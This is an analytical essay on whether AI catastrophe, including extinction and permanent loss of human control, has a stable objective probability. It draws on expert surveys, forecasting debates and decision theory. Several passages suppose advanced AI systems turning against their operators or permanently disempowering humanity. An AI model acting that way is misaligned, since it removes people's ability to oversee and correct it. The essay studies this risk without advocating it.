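Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe raises some of the same problems as estimating how long a lineage will survive. People want a probability that covers decades, during which many of the things that affect it will change. A bad enough catastrophe could happen only once, so nobody could find its probability by counting cases. Whether an AI catastrophe has a stable objective probability depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe.

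### Three different outcomes

Extinction means that no humans are left. After a permanent loss of control, people may survive but can never again overrule the AI systems that shape their future. In a mass-casualty event, AI causes many deaths but the survivors remain in charge. Extinction cannot be more probable than mass deaths, because it includes them, but people could permanently lose control without anyone dying.

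News reports can conflate loss of control with extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, but this is not a forecast of extinction, despite the headline.

Surveys also define the outcome differently. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording that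 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 survey. The median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts considered two outcomes for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The other was a much smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

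For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that they used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They completed three rounds in late 2025. Their definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody died.

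| Who answered | Outcome | Conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, after slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| The same experts | The same catastrophe | By 2100, after rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
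| The same experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Within five years, business as usual | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The 2 per cent and 62 per cent figures concern different events and therefore do not conflict. The first row combines two outcomes, so someone who answered 10 per cent might have thought extinction very unlikely and disempowerment much more likely.

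A question's wording can also decide whether an event counts. The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

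Individual estimates vary far more than the medians. According to Portfolio, 51 per cent of the AI researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates of "doom" from below 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, though not everyone listed means the same thing by "doom". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which may explain part of the disagreement.

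An objective probability could exist despite this spread. People who had never examined a loaded die might disagree just as widely about how often it lands on six.

### Why neither sense removes the probability

If the present state of the world could lead either to a catastrophe or to none, a catastrophe would be contingent in the unpredictability sense. It could still have an objective probability, just as heads has a probability of 0.5 although the same toss could end in tails. Any outcome with an objective probability strictly between 0 and 1 is unpredictable in this sense. But an unpredictable outcome need not have a probability, since unpredictability requires only that more than one outcome be possible.

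Causal dependence makes the probability change as events occur. Suppose that governments may or may not reach an agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems, and that the chance of an agreement is 0.5. A catastrophe has a chance of 0.02 with the agreement and 0.2 without it. Its chance now is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11.

When the negotiations end, the chance of catastrophe will change to 0.02 or 0.2. The catastrophe depends heavily on the agreement, but it still has a definite chance before the negotiations end and a different one afterwards. The traveller's probability of making her connection changed in the same way when her first train came in late.

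Now suppose that the agreement has no definite chance, and that any value *p* from 0.2 to 0.8 is defensible. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.02p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 − 0.18p,

which runs from 0.056 to 0.164. Nothing about the dependence has changed, since the agreement still lowers the risk from 0.2 to 0.02. What has changed is that no single value of *p* is correct.

The later accounts of contingency do not by themselves support denying that an AI catastrophe has a stable objective probability either. Desjardins defines path dependence by comparing probabilities, and Wong defines contingency as an objective probability. Anyone who calls a catastrophe contingent in either sense has therefore already assumed that it has an objective probability. Sensitivity to initial conditions can even make a probability more stable, as it does for the wheel of fortune with narrow strips.

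### Combining dependence with a failure of stability

A better argument for denying a stable probability combines dependence with a problem about the earlier events:

1. Whether there is a catastrophe depends heavily on certain earlier events, such as whether governments reach an agreement.
2. At least one of those events has no stable objective probability.
3. If an outcome depends heavily on an event with no stable probability, and nothing offsets this, the outcome has no stable probability either.
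4. Nothing does offset it.
5. So a catastrophe has no stable objective probability.

The argument needs both of its first two premises. If a fair coin decided whether governments signed, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.11 even if the risk depended heavily on whether they signed. If signing had no definite chance but hardly affected the risk, which was 0.10 with the agreement and 0.12 without it, the chance of catastrophe would range only from 0.104 to 0.116.

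All four failures of stability (too few alternations, conflicting reference classes, earlier events without chances, and new possibilities) could affect the agreement. A single vote might decide it, like a wheel with only two strips. Treaties on nuclear weapons might succeed at a very different rate from treaties on trade. One leader's decision may have no more of a definite chance than a king's abdication. The AI systems that governments will negotiate about may not exist yet.

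A defender of a stable probability can answer that governments will have many chances to agree over several decades, so no single vote matters much. This answer depends on a late agreement still being useful, so it is weaker if dangerous systems might come first.

She can also deny the fourth premise. If governments that refused to sign the agreement would usually impose strict rules at home, the risk would be nearly the same either way, and uncertainty about the agreement would have little effect on the total. Whether governments would behave this way is an empirical question.

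A denial does not strictly require this combination. Suppose that every earlier event has a definite chance, but no fact gives a probability to the last step, in which an advanced system does or does not turn against its operators. The catastrophe would then lack a stable probability even if it did not depend on any earlier event that lacked one. The argument therefore requires a failure of stability, and dependence is the usual way for a failure at one point to affect the final outcome.

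The second premise is more convincing for some outcomes than for others, which makes the argument much stronger for extinction and permanent loss of control than for smaller disasters. AI failures that each kill 50 people could happen many times in many places, so investigators could eventually estimate a rate, as they do for air crashes, though new systems might make the old rate useless. Human extinction can happen at most once, so there is no series of cases from which to estimate a rate.

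Even there, it supports a range of objective probabilities more readily than it supports there being none. In the example, every defensible value of *p* gives a risk between 0.05 and 0.17. But the example assumes the two conditional probabilities are known. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 with the agreement and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it, the total risk would range from 0.028 to 0.33.

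### Whether the builders and institutions matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their central claim, quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "using anything remotely like current techniques". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes losing control of superhuman AI as the default outcome.

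This is a claim of counterfactual robustness, since it implies that changing the company or the country would make no difference. It resembles Sterelny's conditional inevitability, and the condition here is that someone builds such a system. If the claim is true, the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds the system is close to 1, and it is very stable because it doesn't depend on how likely each builder is to get there first.

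A stable probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds superintelligence would not make the overall probability stable. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.99 if somebody builds it and zero if nobody does, and any probability from 0.3 to 0.9 that somebody builds it is defensible. The overall probability then ranges from about 0.30 to 0.89, a much wider range than in the agreement example. On this view, the catastrophe depends almost completely on whether anyone builds superintelligence and hardly at all on who does.

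The phrase "anything remotely like" also leaves the modal range vague. If someone built a superintelligence and nobody died, a defender could say that the techniques had not been remotely like today's. The claim needs an advance list of the techniques it covers. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the book for lacking the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

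The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give institutions a larger role in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe what they consider the median outcome, don't try to quantify probabilities, and recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They also argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence could make things much worse. In slides about the paper, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and that preparations for catastrophic risks need work but are "on track".

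The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) puts the role of choice more strongly: "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable." If so, any probability of catastrophe is below 1, but such a probability may still exist. The Delphi experts treated the outcomes as dependent on policy and still gave probabilities for them. According to IDM, their estimates fell for all 24 risks when they assumed that people would adopt cost-effective safeguards, but five stayed above 10 per cent.

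Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is a normal technology. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The two sides therefore differ partly over which histories belong in the modal range. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers only histories in which someone builds superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor are making a forecast for the coming decades, in which institutions adapt as the technology spreads.

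If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the risk might be small whatever governments do, perhaps between 0.001 and 0.01. The gap is only 0.009, so the probability looks stable by the measure used for the wheel of fortune. But the higher risk is ten times the lower, and for an outcome as bad as extinction, that difference could change what is worth doing. For rare catastrophes, an investigator should report the ratio between the highest and lowest values as well as the gap.

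### The criticism of risk estimates

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has justified a figure for the probability of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways to justify one.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class for extinction from AI. They mention attempts to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes, but think none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that this case differs from car accidents only in degree.

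A reliable theory can sometimes replace a record of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to destroy civilisation. The unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance, and we have no comparable theory of either.

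That leaves a forecaster's own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

A good record on other questions does not settle whose estimate of AI catastrophe risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives an event's true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that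 the first would score better under a logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, it would take around a trillion.

Those numbers depend on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, about a thousand questions would be enough under either rule, because luck would affect both scores in much the same way. This kind of exaggeration is therefore easier to detect by scoring than the example suggests. But skill at forecasting a thousand other rare events might still not carry over to AI, so the objection about reference classes remains.

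In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replies that probabilities make it possible to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning. This is a good reason to state forecasts as numbers, but a weaker reason to trust a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects.

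In a comment below their essay, a reader raises a different problem. To estimate the risk from asteroids, we can ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one. But people have to build AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so there is no obvious baseline in which people develop AI and do nothing about its safety. A probability of catastrophe "by default" therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies which precautions the range of histories includes. The same applies to "business as usual" in the Delphi study.

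Most of this criticism concerns what anyone can know. The chance of drawing red from a bag is the same whether or not anyone has looked inside. Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and that they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. For their case against a reference class to support the stronger conclusion that there is no stable objective probability, several classes would have to remain reasonable and still give different probabilities after we had learned everything we feasibly could.

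### Belief and decision without an objective probability

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he added that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable. The two remarks are consistent if the 10 per cent figure is a degree of belief.

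Degrees of belief can be reasonable or unreasonable even when there is no objective probability for them to match. In the agreement example, the risk of a catastrophe is 0.02 if governments sign and 0.2 if they don't. Someone who accepts those figures and believes to degree 0.6 that governments will sign should believe in a catastrophe to degree 0.2 − 0.18 × 0.6, or about 0.09. Saying 0.3 would contradict those figures, because no probability of an agreement could give a total above 0.2. If she learned that the negotiations had failed, she should move to 0.2. Evidence about AI systems or governments could also lead her to revise the figures she started with.

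A decision may not require the unstable probability at all. Suppose that a diplomatic effort would raise the chance of an agreement by 0.1, whatever that chance is now. It would lower the risk of catastrophe by

0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018,

whether *p* rose from 0.2 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.8. If we can put a finite figure on the loss from a catastrophe, the effort is worth making when it costs less than 1.8 per cent of that loss. To work this out, a government needs to know how much the agreement would help and how much the effort would improve its prospects, but not how likely the agreement was to begin with.

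Another approach is to start from the decision and ask how high the risk would have to be to change it. A doctoral researcher argues in a comment on a newsletter by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the probability of doom matters only in relation to specific decisions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly asks what maximum risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. If every defensible estimate falls on the same side of that threshold, the planner does not need to choose among them.

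Narayanan and Kapoor warn against multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous loss. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent countless future lives, even a tiny risk of it can outweigh everything else. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In another comment below their essay, a reader replies that governments should also ask which policies would help if the risk were high. The reader is right, because uncertainty about the risk is not evidence that it is low. The same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

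A range of estimates is enough to settle some choices but not others. On the wider ranges, the risk is 0.01 to 0.05 with the agreement and 0.1 to 0.4 without it, so the agreement lowers the risk by between 0.05 and 0.39. The diplomatic effort would lower it by between 0.005 and 0.039. The effort is therefore worth making on every estimate if it costs 0.3 per cent of the loss, and on none if it costs 5 per cent. If it costs 2 per cent, the answer depends on the estimate, and the government has to rely on its best guess within the range or decide how much it is willing to pay to guard against the worst case.
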